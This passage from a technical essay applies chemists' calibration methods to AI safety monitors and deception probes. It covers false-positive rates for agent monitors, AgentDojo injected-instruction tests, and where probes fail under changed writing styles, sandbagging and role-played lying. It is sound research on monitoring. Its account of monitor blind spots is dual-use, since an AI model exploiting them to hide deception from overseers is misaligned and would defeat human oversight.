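All of these numbers assume independent cases. The phosphorus blanks show how easily that assumption fails:

| Date of analysis | Blank results |
|---|---|
| 24 August | −0.003, −0.007, −0.002 |
| 30 August | 0.005, 0.006 |
| 1 September | −0.018, −0.019 |

Blanks from the same date differ by at most 0.005, while blanks from different dates differ by up to 0.025. The standard deviation within a date is about 0.002, a fifth of the overall standard deviation. A laboratory that ran all seven blanks on one day would probably have seen only this smaller variation. Currie warns that successive instrument readings give a false impression of precision for this reason. EPA's three-date rule offers some protection, but these seven blanks give little more information about day-to-day changes than three blanks would.

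For a monitor of AI agents, the task corresponds to the date. Turns within a task share a topic, a set of tools and a user's writing style, and repeated attempts at the same task share most of these too. So 1,000 turns from ten tasks may provide little more information than ten blanks. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026), which describes a detector for signals hidden in generated text, handles this correctly. It used 16,384 outputs in 512 groups, recorded the highest score in each group, and set the threshold at the highest of those 512 scores. The resulting bound on the false positive rate, 1/513 per group, depends only on the number of groups.

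The choice of unit also changes the false positive rate itself. Suppose a benign turn raises an alarm with probability *p*, and a task has *n* turns. The task stays free of alarms only if every turn does. If the turns are independent, that happens with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the probability of at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Turns in the task | 1% per turn | 5% per turn |
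|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The false-alarm rate per task can be higher than it would be if turns were independent. It is highest when no task has more than one false alarm, at *np*, or 50% for ten turns at 5% each. If either every turn in a task raises a false alarm or none does, the rate per task is only 5%. A developer therefore can't use the rate per turn alone to predict how many tasks will raise a false alarm.

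People who monitor groundwater near waste sites have the same problem, since they test many wells for many substances. A guide from the standards body ASTM (2017) notes that one round of monitoring can involve hundreds of tests, so even with a 1% false positive rate per test, at least one false alarm is virtually certain. With 300 independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is 95%.

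Counting turns instead of tasks doesn't make a large enough sample easier to collect. To keep the false positive rate at 1% per 20-turn task, the rate per turn has to be about 0.05%. Certifying that rate takes 5,962 independent turns, almost exactly the number in 299 tasks. Turns from the same task aren't independent, so the developer would need the 299 tasks anyway.

The simplest solution is to treat the highest score from each benign task as one blank. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false alarm rate this way, counting a safe text once if any step in it raises an alarm. This works however similar the turns within a task are, provided the tasks are independent of one another and about as long as those in deployment.

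### Gao's audit of activation monitors

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Xueping Gao of Alibaba Cloud applies these rules to activation monitors on four benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks don't involve agents. In Models Under Pressure, the monitor has to recognise high-stakes requests. In the benchmark Gao labels LASR, it predicts whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request, before the model has written anything.

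The other two benchmarks test agents built on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. AgentDojo hides malicious instructions in what an agent's tools return, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will follow them. In ST-WebAgentBench, an agent operates customer-management software through a browser, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will fail at its task.

Gao used separate data to train each monitor, to set its threshold and to test it. For the two agent benchmarks, the whole plan was fixed before any test results existed. The thresholds were meant to keep false alarms within a budget of 5% or 10% of benign cases, with 95% confidence. Gao also required a detection rate of at least 80% at both budgets. These are the results for the main activation monitor on each benchmark:

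| Benchmark | One case | Benign cases behind the threshold | AUROC | 5% budget: false positives, detection | 10% budget: false positives, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | An input | 69 | 0.94 | 1.0%, 50% | 2.0%, 65% |
| LASR | A request | 372 | 0.93 | 1.8%, 72% | 8.7%, 78% |
| AgentDojo | Ten attempts at a task | 100 | 0.80 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | A task template | 23 | 0.87 | No threshold | No threshold |

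None of the monitors reached 80% at both budgets. On Models Under Pressure, a text-only monitor still caught 38% of high-stakes inputs at the 5% budget, and adding activations raised this to 64%. On AgentDojo, adding activations gave no improvement.

In the AgentDojo test, the agent attempted each task ten times and sometimes obeyed the hidden instruction in only some of the attempts. A task's highest-scoring safe attempt counts towards the false positive rate, and its highest-scoring unsafe attempt counts towards the detection rate. Seventy-five tasks had a scored safe attempt and 38 had a scored unsafe one, with 31 tasks in both groups.

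Gao also tested a second activation monitor on AgentDojo. It averages activations over the agent's whole prompt, while the main one reads the last token. The second monitor's AUROC was much better, at 0.922, but it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% budget and four at the 10% budget. The false positive rate of 18.7% is for the last-token monitor, and the two monitors that used text had a rate of 20.0%.

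The monitor caught nothing despite an AUROC of 0.922. This may be partly because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the threshold has to allow for the highest score in up to ten safe attempts, which will usually be higher than the score of a typical one. The threshold may also have been too high for the test tasks. It was the second highest of 100 benign scores for the 5% budget and the fifth highest for the 10% budget. About 3.7 of the 75 benign test cases should have exceeded the fifth highest score, but none did. That would happen by chance about 6% of the time, so it is only weak evidence that the threshold was too high.

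EPA's 99th percentile of 100 blanks is also the second highest result. EPA treats that result as a limit with 99% confidence. Gao uses the second highest score for a 5% false positive budget, because 100 benign cases can certify only that the true rate is below 4.7%. A developer would need 473 cases to certify a 1% rate with the second highest score.

Gao's results for AgentDojo are rough. The test had 38 unsafe cases and the plan called for at least 40, so Gao labels it as having insufficient support. Even a monitor with a true detection rate of 7% would miss all 38 cases about 6% of the time. The results also depend heavily on treating ten attempts as one case. When Gao used one attempt per task and recalculated the thresholds, the combined monitor's detection rate at the 10% budget ranged from 0% to 96%, depending on which attempt was used.

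### Which failures more blanks can cure

ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 benign cases, fewer than the 29 needed to certify a 10% false positive rate, so Gao set no finite threshold and the monitor never raised an alarm. The resulting false positive rate was zero, which Gao rightly does not count as a success. More benign cases would solve this problem, but they have to come from new task templates. The test set already had plenty of scored steps, with 2,237 from only 173 runs.

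The main problem on LASR was that too many refusals scored no higher than ordinary requests. Gao had enough benign cases, 372, to certify both budgets, and using more of the existing data to set the threshold didn't raise detection enough. Even a less cautious 5% threshold, without the 95% guarantee, caught only 75% of refusals. Improving detection requires a better probe. In one experiment, Gao trained a probe to perform well at false positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% budget rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% budget lowered detection from 72% to 57%.

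Models Under Pressure probably had both problems. Gao emphasises the overlap between the scores, but the small sample also seems to have reduced detections. With 69 benign cases, the only threshold Gao could certify as having a false positive rate of at most 5% was the highest score, which had a rate of 1.0% in the test and caught 50% of high-stakes inputs. The third highest score had a rate of 2.0% and caught 65%. With a few hundred more benign cases, Gao could probably have certified a threshold close to the third highest score, though it would still have missed the 80% target.

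The 18.7% false positive rate on AgentDojo has a different cause. The threshold was the fifth highest of 100 benign scores, so about 3.7 of the 75 benign test cases should have exceeded it, but 14 did. If both sets came from the same population, a result this high would occur about 0.2% of the time, so the test tasks almost certainly differed from the ones used to set the threshold. The developer needs benign cases from the new population, because collecting more of the old tasks would only have made the threshold more precise for the old population.

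Currie makes the same distinction between the population a laboratory has sampled and the population it wants to know about. An error that stays fixed throughout the sample doesn't show up as variation, so the uncertainty looks smaller than it is. EPA's quarterly measurements help account for one such error, which comes from testing an instrument only when it is in good condition after servicing. They don't account for differences between river water and the clean water in the blanks, and running thousands of clean-water blanks wouldn't either.

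A mismatch can also affect only part of the traffic. At the 5% budget on AgentDojo, the text-only monitor had a false positive rate of 2.7% overall, but both of its false alarms came from tasks in the workplace chat program Slack, where the rate was 14.3%. Two false alarms are too few to establish a rate for Slack, but they show that one group can have a much higher rate even when the average is acceptable. The 95% guarantee covers only the mixture of tasks used to set the threshold. A developer who wants to certify a 1% false positive rate for each of ten kinds of traffic needs 299 independent benign cases of each kind, or 2,990 in all.

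## Removing baselines and interfering signals from activations

Each kind of traffic needs its own benign cases because scores are distributed differently for each kind. If a developer could remove the part of the score that comes from topic and style, a single threshold might work for several kinds. Chemists do something similar when their instrument records a spectrum, which has readings at many wavelengths. The analyte and the background usually have spectra with different shapes, so chemists can often separate the two signals using the sample's own spectrum.

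### Fitting a smooth curve under the peaks

In many spectra, the analyte produces narrow peaks on top of a slowly changing baseline. Eilers and Boelens (2005), in *Baseline Correction with Asymmetric Least Squares Smoothing*, describe a way to estimate that baseline from the spectrum alone. Given the readings *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the method looks for the curve *z* that minimises

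Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>(*y*<sub>i</sub> − *z*<sub>i</sub>)² + λ Σ (*z*<sub>i</sub> − 2*z*<sub>i−1</sub> + *z*<sub>i−2</sub>)²

The first sum penalises distance from the readings. The second penalises bending, because the expression in brackets is zero when three neighbouring points lie on a straight line. A large λ therefore gives a stiff curve.

The asymmetry comes from the weights. A reading above the curve gets the weight *p*, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, and a reading below it gets 1 − *p*. With *p* at 0.01, a reading below the curve counts 99 times as much as one above it, so peaks barely raise the curve. Since the weights depend on the curve, the algorithm starts with equal weights, fits a curve, updates the weights and repeats. Five to ten rounds are usually enough.

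Suppose the readings are 1, 1, 11, 1 and 1, so the baseline is 1 and the peak is 10 units high. With a very large λ, the fitted curve has to be a straight line. If all points have equal weight, that line is at 3 and the peak is 8 units high. With *p* at 0.01, the line drops to 1.03 and the peak is 9.97 units high.

The method assumes that the baseline is smoother than the peaks and that the peaks all point the same way. The analyst has to choose λ and *p*, often by eye. If λ is too small, the curve bends upwards under the peaks and the subtraction removes some of the analyte's signal. Eilers and Boelens found broad and overlapping peaks hard to handle for this reason. If *p* is too small, the curve runs along the bottom of the noise. For evenly spaced values from 0.01 to 0.99, a *p* of 0.001 gives a constant baseline of 0.035 instead of the mean, 0.5, so pure noise would look like signal.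 *Baseline correction using asymmetrically reweighted penalized least squares smoothing* (2015) addresses this by giving similar weights to noise on either side of the baseline.

### Whether token scores have a baseline

A probe's token scores also form a series, indexed by position in the text instead of wavelength. A developer could run the same algorithm on them, but no published monitor seems to do so, and the algorithm would probably work badly.

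The best evidence comes from research on emotions, not safety monitoring. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) studied 171 emotion vectors in Google's Gemma 2 27B. Each vector is a direction in the activations that represents one emotion, and it scores every token much as a linear probe does. Emotional passages tended to score high as a whole, but at least 52% of the vectors scored highest on a structural token that expresses no concept. When a document contained the name of the emotion, the highest score fell on that word only 6.1% of the time.

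The narrow peaks were often uninformative, and the useful signal was spread over whole passages. Asymmetric least squares would keep the peaks and remove the signal spread over passages. If every token of a deceptive answer scores 5, the fitted baseline is 5 and the corrected scores are all zero, while an honest answer with one spike on a comma keeps its spike. Topic and style probably add a slowly changing component to the scores, but deception can last just as long, so smoothness can't distinguish its effect from theirs.

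### Net analyte signal

Chemists can also treat each spectrum as a vector and separate substances by the direction of their spectra. *Net Analyte Signal Calculation in Multivariate Calibration* (Lorber, Faber and Kowalski, 1997) defines the net analyte signal as the part of the analyte's spectrum that is orthogonal to the spectra of all the other substances. Some mixture of the other substances could produce the rest of the analyte's spectrum, so only the orthogonal part is unique to the analyte.

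Let the columns of a matrix *S* hold the interferents' spectra, and let *r* be the measured spectrum. The net signal is

*r*<sub>net</sub> = (*I* − *SS*<sup>+</sup>)*r*

where *I* is the identity matrix and *S*<sup>+</sup> is the pseudoinverse of *S*. The product *SS*<sup>+</sup>*r* is the mixture of interferents that comes closest to *r*, and subtracting it leaves the part they can't explain.

Suppose an instrument measures at two wavelengths, and one unit of the interferent gives the reading (4, 3) while one unit of the analyte gives (1, 2). The direction (−0.6, 0.8) is orthogonal to (4, 3), and one unit of analyte has a component of −0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1 along it. A sample with 3 units of analyte and 5 of interferent gives (23, 21). Its component along the same direction is −0.6 × 23 + 0.8 × 21 = 3, which is the amount of analyte, and it would still be 3 if the sample had 500 units of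 interferent.

Removing the interferent's contribution also weakens the analyte's signal. The analyte's full spectrum has a length of √5, or about 2.24, but the part that remains has a length of only 1. Lorber and colleagues call the ratio of these lengths, here 45%, the selectivity. It equals the sine of the angle between the two spectra. If the noise at each wavelength has a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in the estimated amount is 0.1 units. An analyte spectrum of (1, 0.8) is almost parallel to the interferent's, so the net signal is only 0.04 and the same noise produces an error of 2.5 units. If the spectra are exactly parallel, the net signal is zero and the amount can't be estimated.

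The method also assumes that the chemist knows every interferent. In the first example, one unit of an unknown substance whose reading is (0, 1) would add 0.8 to the net signal, and the chemist would report 0.8 units of analyte that aren't there. Currie warns about both problems.

A measurement can still be useful when selectivity is low. Lorber and colleagues calculated the net signal for protein in ground wheat from infrared reflectance at six wavelengths, and found that it made up between 0 and 2% of the total signal.

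They also showed how to find the net signal without the interferents' pure spectra. The chemist measures the spectra of samples with known amounts of analyte, removes the analyte's contribution and treats everything left as interference. Ordinary regression does something close to this automatically, because its coefficients are proportional to the net analyte signal. A linear probe similarly learns to avoid directions that vary a lot in the training data without helping to separate the classes. But if all the training texts are English chat, the probe can't learn from them to avoid the directions that distinguish chat from code.

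### Subtracting neutral text from activations

Researchers who study how models represent concepts often subtract an average. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) takes the mean activation over 100 varied words and subtracts it from the activation for a word like "Jupiter", to isolate what is distinctive about that word. For a linear probe, subtracting a fixed vector *m* achieves very little:

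*w*·(*x* − *m*) + *b* = *w*·*x* + (*b* − *w*·*m*)

Subtracting the same *m* from every activation shifts every score by the same amount, just as zeroing an instrument's background shifts every reading. Subtraction can help only when *m* differs between kinds of text or versions of the model, and the developer then needs benign examples of each.

Projection is closer to the net analyte signal. It uses principal components, the directions along which a set of activations varies most, in decreasing order of variance. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied emotion vectors in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. To clean the vectors, they computed the principal components of emotionally neutral transcripts, took enough of them to cover 50% of the variance, and removed those directions from every vector. *Reading Between The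 Lines* (2026), which uses emotion vectors in legal simulations, gives the formula as

*v* = (*I* − *UU*<sup>T</sup>)*ṽ*

where *ṽ* is the original vector and the columns of *U* are the components to remove. This is the chemists' projection, with neutral components instead of interferents' spectra. Cleaning the vector has the same effect on the score as cleaning every activation.

Hollowell repeated the procedure on Gemma with 500 neutral dialogues, which removed 18% of the variance in the emotion vectors. In *Reading Between The Lines*, the cleaned vectors gave the correct emotion an average rank of 3.9 out of 23, compared with 12 for guessing. The vectors therefore work, but this result doesn't measure how much the projection helped.

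A chemist removes the spectra of particular substances, while this procedure removes the directions along which activations vary most in neutral text. It may therefore remove some directions that cause no interference and miss a weak interferent.

### Which components carry a deception probe to new data

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, a paper from a workshop at the ICML 2026 conference, provides evidence from safety monitoring that variance is a poor guide. Its probes read Llama 3.1 8B and learn from the role-playing data. Two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' test scenarios were hard for them: concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging. The study computed the 100 largest principal components of the training activations and trained probes on different subsets of them:

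| Probe | AUROC, insider trading report | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-playing, whole activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-playing, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-playing, components chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test dataset, all 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

About 15 components were enough for a probe trained on role-playing to perform nearly as well as one trained on the test dataset itself. Choosing the same number of components by variance, or by how heavily the original probe weighted them, gave much worse results on both datasets. The poor results from choosing by weight suggest that the original probe had relied on features specific to the role-playing data.

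However, the search for the best components used labelled deceptive examples from the test datasets, and a developer who had those could train on them instead. Having the language model choose the components is more practical because it needs no test data. For each component, the model read the training examples at either end and rated how well the contrast between them would carry over to other settings. Its choices achieved 78% of the possible improvement on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging.

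Even with this improvement, the monitor would be weak. If scores followed bell curves of equal width, raising the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 would raise detection from 6% to 26% at a 1% false positive rate on honest responses from the same dataset. The study used one model and one training set, so we don't know whether the improvement holds for others.

### Background models

A background model estimates what score a text would get from its surface features alone. The idea has a history in out-of-distribution detection, where the task is to recognise inputs unlike a model's training data. The probability that a model assigns to an input depends heavily on general statistics, such as how common each letter is. In 2019, Jie Ren and colleagues at Google trained a second model on randomly altered inputs, so that it learned mostly those statistics, and used the difference

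log *P*<sub>model</sub>(*x*) − log *P*<sub>background</sub>(*x*)

as the score. Whatever both models have learned cancels. In 2021, Ren and colleagues applied the same idea to activations. They measured how far an input lay from each class in the training data and subtracted its distance from the training data as a whole.

Researchers have used similar comparisons to determine whether a text was in a language model's training data. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) uses probes to study contaminated benchmarks rather than safety monitoring. The probe is meant to distinguish suspect questions from questions the model has never seen, but it may succeed only because the two sets differ in style. On WikiMIA, a common test dataset, a classifier that made no use of the model under test reached 86% accuracy.

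Subtracting that classifier's accuracy from the probe's gave false positive rates from 3% to 99% in Braun's simulations, depending on how many features the classifier had. Braun instead looks at how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. To estimate the background, Braun splits the unseen questions into two groups that differ in some surface feature and trains probes to separate them. The model has seen neither group, so any pattern across layers has to come from the text. This baseline varied by up to 29 percentage points between layers on WikiMIA, but by only three or four on well-matched sets.

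The correction then almost led to a false discovery. Braun tested models whose developers had deliberately added benchmark questions to the training data, either 7 or 50 times. One of the four tests, with 7 copies, gave a *p*-value of 0.0075, so chance alone would produce a result this strong less than 1% of the time. But that calculation treated the baseline as exact. When Braun re-estimated the baseline from eight random splits, its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution, the distribution of results expected by chance.

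Independent variances add, as they do for a paired blank. In the test with the low *p*-value, the omitted standard deviation was 1.31 times the one the calculation had assumed, so the total was √(1 + 1.31²) = 1.65 times the assumed value. The *p*-value rose to 0.0745, and Braun reported no detection. The ordering of the results was also suspicious, because 50 copies should leave a stronger trace than 7.

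An error in a topic's estimated background shifts the monitor's corrected score for every text on that topic. If a developer estimates each topic's background from four benign texts whose scores have a standard deviation of 1, the estimates will typically be off by about 0.5. A topic whose estimate is 0.5 too low will have a false positive rate of 3.4% instead of 1% until the developer measures the background again.

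### A correction fitted on one kind of text

A correction can also be precise on the data used to fit it but wrong on other data. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, study probes that predict whether a model has answered a maths problem correctly. To test whether the probes relied on an answer's surface features, they recorded seven of these, including length and number of digits. They then fitted a linear map that predicts activations from these features, subtracted its predictions from the activations, and trained a probe on what was left.

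They prove what happens when someone applies this correction to a new domain. Let *X* be the surface features of the new texts, *B*<sub>old</sub> the map from the original domain and *B*<sub>new</sub> the map that would be right for the new one. The corrected activations are

*R* = *R*\* + *X*(*B*<sub>new</sub> − *B*<sub>old</sub>)

where *R*\* is what the right map would have left. The last term is an error that uncorrected activations don't have. Suppose a benign score rises by 0.02 per word in the original domain but by only 0.01 in the new one. For a text of 300 words the correction subtracts 6 when it should subtract 3, so the score is 3 too low. For 100 words it is 1 too low. The corrected score still depends on length, now in the opposite direction. If length had no effect at all in the new domain, the correction would create a dependence where there was none.

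The equation doesn't determine whether the extra term helps or hurts. When Gulati and Wunder moved their probes from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to the harder MATH dataset, the corrected probes lost more than the uncorrected ones:

| Model | AUROC lost without the correction | AUROC lost with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.106 | 0.335 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.125 | 0.249 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.270 | 0.405 |

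The corrected Llama probe scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. In the other direction, from MATH to GSM8K, the corrected probes scored only 0.006 to 0.045 below the uncorrected ones. Gulati and Wunder don't claim that the error term caused the losses, because the models' numerical precision and the maximum answer length changed along with the dataset.

### When signal and interferent always occur together

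None of these methods can separate two things that never vary independently in the training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a simple game directly relevant to deception monitors. A model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be learning either. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. A chemist would have the same problem if every calibration sample contained equal amounts of the analyte and the interferent.

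With a rival, the labels for truth and for the prescribed answer are always opposite, so a probe's AUROCs for detecting the two add up to 1. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on ally conversations then scored an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival conversations, which means it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

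The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not account for all of the improvement. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may have read only a copy of it. Aliasing also doesn't always reverse the result. In two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, probes trained on ally conversations still reached 0.815 and 0.969.

Checking a probe on more conversations with allies wouldn't reveal the problem. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B different system prompts and compared a probe retrained for each prompt with one trained only once. For one prompt, both probes were perfect on new ally conversations, but on rival conversations the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the probe trained once scored 0.986.

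Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, consider scores that mix a target with a nuisance, where both follow the same bell curve and vary independently. They prove that even unlimited unlabelled scores can't reveal which direction is the target, because rotating one into the other leaves the distribution unchanged. They therefore rewrite a text to change its length or formatting but not its content. Subtracting the original scores from the new ones cancels the target and leaves the nuisance plus noise. This is like adding a known amount of interferent to a sample. On panels of language models that grade answers, this method reduced the average error by up to 26.8% compared with earlier methods. A developer could apply it to a probe by rewriting benign conversations in other styles, provided the rewriting leaves the monitored behaviour unchanged.

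### Over-subtraction

Removing a known nuisance direction also removes some of the signal if the signal lies partly along it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) gives an example from a guard, a model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe. The study measured how the guard's activations changed on average when requests became more explicit. Adding that change to the activations of mildly worded requests made the guard more likely to call them unsafe, although their text was the same. When the study first removed the part of the change along the guard's direction for harm, about half of the effect remained.

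Blunt wording is therefore an interferent, but it also seems to overlap with harm. Projecting it out completely would probably remove some of the harm signal too, much as subtracting a baseline that bends up under a peak removes part of the analyte's signal.

A simple model shows when the loss is worth accepting. Suppose harmful text moves activations by 4 units along the direction that the probe reads, and that random noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The nuisance direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the probe's direction, and differences in style add further spread along it. These are the detection rates at a 1% false positive rate:

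| Extra standard deviation from style | No removal | Full removal | Best partial removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 81% | 95% (remove nothing) |
| 1 | 87% | 81% | 90% (remove half) |
| 3 | 35% | 81% | 83% (remove 90%) |

Full removal lowers the detection rate by 14 percentage points when style doesn't vary and raises it by 46 when style varies a lot. It also keeps the false positive rate in the first row at 1% if a new group of users writes in a style that moves benign activations by 2 units along the nuisance direction. Without removal, that rate would rise to 13%.

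Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Post-Training Feature Shifts for LLM Data Contamination Detection*, shrink the unwanted directions instead of removing them completely, because those directions may also contain evidence that a text was in the training data. Their method detects training data from a model's written output, not its activations. The shrinkage improved the detection rate at a 5% false positive rate by up to 15%. They chose the amount of shrinkage by how far it lowered the scores of texts known not to be in the training data, which are their blanks. This doesn't measure how far it also lowered the scores of real training texts.

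In the simple model, the best fraction to remove depends only on how widely benign text varies along the nuisance direction, so a developer could estimate that fraction from benign traffic. The resulting detection rate also depends on how much the nuisance direction overlaps with the signal, and measuring that overlap requires harmful examples.

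## Matrix effects: deception probes in unfamiliar styles and datasets

Subtracting a background is enough only if deception raises a probe's score by roughly the same amount in every kind of text. In chemistry, the equivalent assumption often fails because other substances in a sample change how strongly the instrument responds to the analyte. Chemists measure this change by adding a known amount of analyte to the sample and seeing how much the signal rises. Developers of deception probes have tried similar corrections, with mixed results, but they can't add a known amount of deception to a text.

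### Ion suppression in milk and beef

In *Development and Validation of an LC-MS/MS Method for the Quantification of Methenamine*, Park, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for residues of methenamine, a drug that Korea doesn't allow in dairy cattle. They used a mass spectrometer, which gives molecules an electric charge and then counts the charged molecules, or ions, of a particular mass. Other substances that reach the instrument at the same time can stop the drug from picking up a charge, which is called ion suppression.

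To measure the matrix effect, researchers compared the calibration slope for methenamine in pure solvent with the slope in extracts of drug-free milk and beef. The slope was 84.7% lower in milk and 97.9% lower in beef. If a laboratory calibrated its instrument with pure solvent, milk with 40 micrograms per kilogram, four times the Korean limit, would seem to contain about 6 and would pass. Beef with the same amount would seem to contain less than 1.

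The Analytical Methods Committee's *Standard additions* (2009) calls a matrix effect rotational if it changes the slope of the calibration line. A background from other substances shifts the whole line up, which is a translational effect. Both can produce the same wrong reading for a given sample, so the chemist needs readings at two or more amounts of analyte to tell them apart.

### Four remedies

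Park and colleagues used matrix-matched calibration, preparing the calibration solutions in blank milk for milk samples and in blank beef for beef samples. The solutions and the samples then have the same slope and, on average, the same background. But a perfectly matched blank isn't always available, as *Comparison of calibration strategies for accurate quantitation by isotope dilution mass spectrometry* points out.

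Standard addition avoids this problem by using the sample itself as the matrix. Suppose a sample gives a signal of 0.20, and the signal rises to 0.30 after the chemist adds 10 units of analyte. The slope is 0.10/10 = 0.01 per unit, so the original sample contained 0.20/0.01 = 20 units. The next table shows what happens to the same sample under each kind of matrix effect:

| Matrix effect | Signal | Signal after adding 10 units | Calculated amount | True amount |
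|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.30 | 20 | 20 |
| Slope halved | 0.10 | 0.15 | 20 | 20 |
| Background of 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 30 | 20 |

The method corrects the slope because suppression affects the added analyte in the same way as the original. It doesn't correct the background, which is present in both readings and is counted as 10 extra units of analyte. The Analytical Methods Committee therefore advises chemists to remove any background separately before using the method.

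A third remedy is an internal standard, a known amount of a very similar substance that the chemist adds to every sample. The best choice is usually the analyte itself with some atoms replaced by heavier isotopes, so the instrument can tell the two apart by mass. If the matrix halves both signals, their ratio stays the same. *Production and certification of BOTS-1*, which describes a reference sample of beef with drug residues, reports that such standards largely cancelled ion suppression of up to 73%. They don't protect against every background, because an interferent can add to the signal at the analyte's mass without affecting the standard's (*Analysis of Ergot Alkaloids*).

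Spike recovery is a check on the other methods. The chemist adds a known amount of analyte to a blank sample, runs the whole procedure and calculates how much of the added analyte was measured. Park and colleagues recovered between 78% and 103%, within the accepted range of 70% to 120%. The official Korean method had recovered only about 20% from milk. Many laboratories would have missed this loss, because they add their calibration standards before extraction. The standards lose as much analyte as the samples do, so the calculated recovery looks good.

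### Probes in unfamiliar styles

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested whether a change of style has a similar effect on deception probes, using Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Linear probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data but performed much worse when the style changed. An online summary of the paper lists eight styles, including pirate talk, Shakespearean English and sarcasm, and gives an average AUROC across them of 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the largest, which is no better than guessing.

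These averages suggest that each AUROC compares honest and deceptive answers in the same style. If so, a shift in the background can't explain the collapse, because it would leave the AUROC unchanged. The gap between the two groups' scores must have shrunk relative to their spread, which corresponds to a loss of slope.

Kumar then added text in several styles to the training data. The new probes had average AUROCs of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles that weren't in that data. This is the counterpart of matrix-matched calibration, but a chemist wouldn't expect the benefit to carry over to new materials, since calibrating in milk and cheese doesn't give the right slope for beef. Training on several styles makes a feature less useful if it separates the classes in only one of them.

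Even with these results, a probe could miss many deceptive answers. If scores for honest and deceptive answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.998 corresponds to 96% detection at a 1% false positive rate on honest answers in the same style. An AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 corresponds to only 71% to 75%. A developer would also need to check the background in each style.

The probes also did not transfer well between types of deception. Kumar ruled out a poor choice of layer as the explanation. A probe limited to one dimension reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80 even on familiar data, while five or more dimensions recovered most of the signal. The evidence of deception therefore seems to be spread over many weak features, which may differ between datasets.

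### When lies score lower than honest answers

On some datasets the ranking is worse than random. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tested a probe trained on contrasting instructions, like the one Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used, on ten other datasets. Its AUROC ranged from 0.984 for a game in which the model has to lie convincingly to 0.374 for one part of MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict what they know. At an AUROC of 0.374, if the scores for honest answers and lies follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers flags only about 0.3% of lies.

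Subtracting a background can't repair this. Suppose honest answers in a dataset score 2 on average and lies score 1. Subtracting 2 from every score moves the averages to 0 and −1, so the lies still score lower. Reversing the sign of every score would raise the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.626, but the developer would need labelled lies from that dataset to know that the sign was wrong. Reversing the sign on every dataset would also turn the AUROC of 0.984 into 0.016.

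An AUROC below 0.5 can also occur when the slope is positive. Suppose lying adds 1 to the score in each of two contexts, but honest answers average 0 in the first context and 3 in the second. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each group. If 80% of the lies come from the first context and 80% of the honest answers come from the second, the combined AUROC is 0.33. Subtracting each context's own background raises it to 0.76. A negative slope and a difference in background call for different remedies. To distinguish them, a developer needs honest and deceptive answers from the same context, just as a chemist needs readings at two amounts of analyte.

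An example in the MASK data suggests that the slope really is negative in some contexts. The model played a company spokesperson and was asked whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before two crashes. The probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* suggests that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. Jayabahu produced a similar reversal with a model that lies to rivals, but doesn't claim that the same mechanism explains the 0.374.

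The activations may still contain useful information when a probe's rankings are reversed. When a separate probe was trained on each dataset in the study, nine of the ten reached at least 0.993 on held-out examples.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) use a correction that shows both the value and limits of a paired blank. They append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" to a response and fill in the model's reply, once with "Yes" and once with "No". They score both versions and subtract the "No" score from the "Yes" score.

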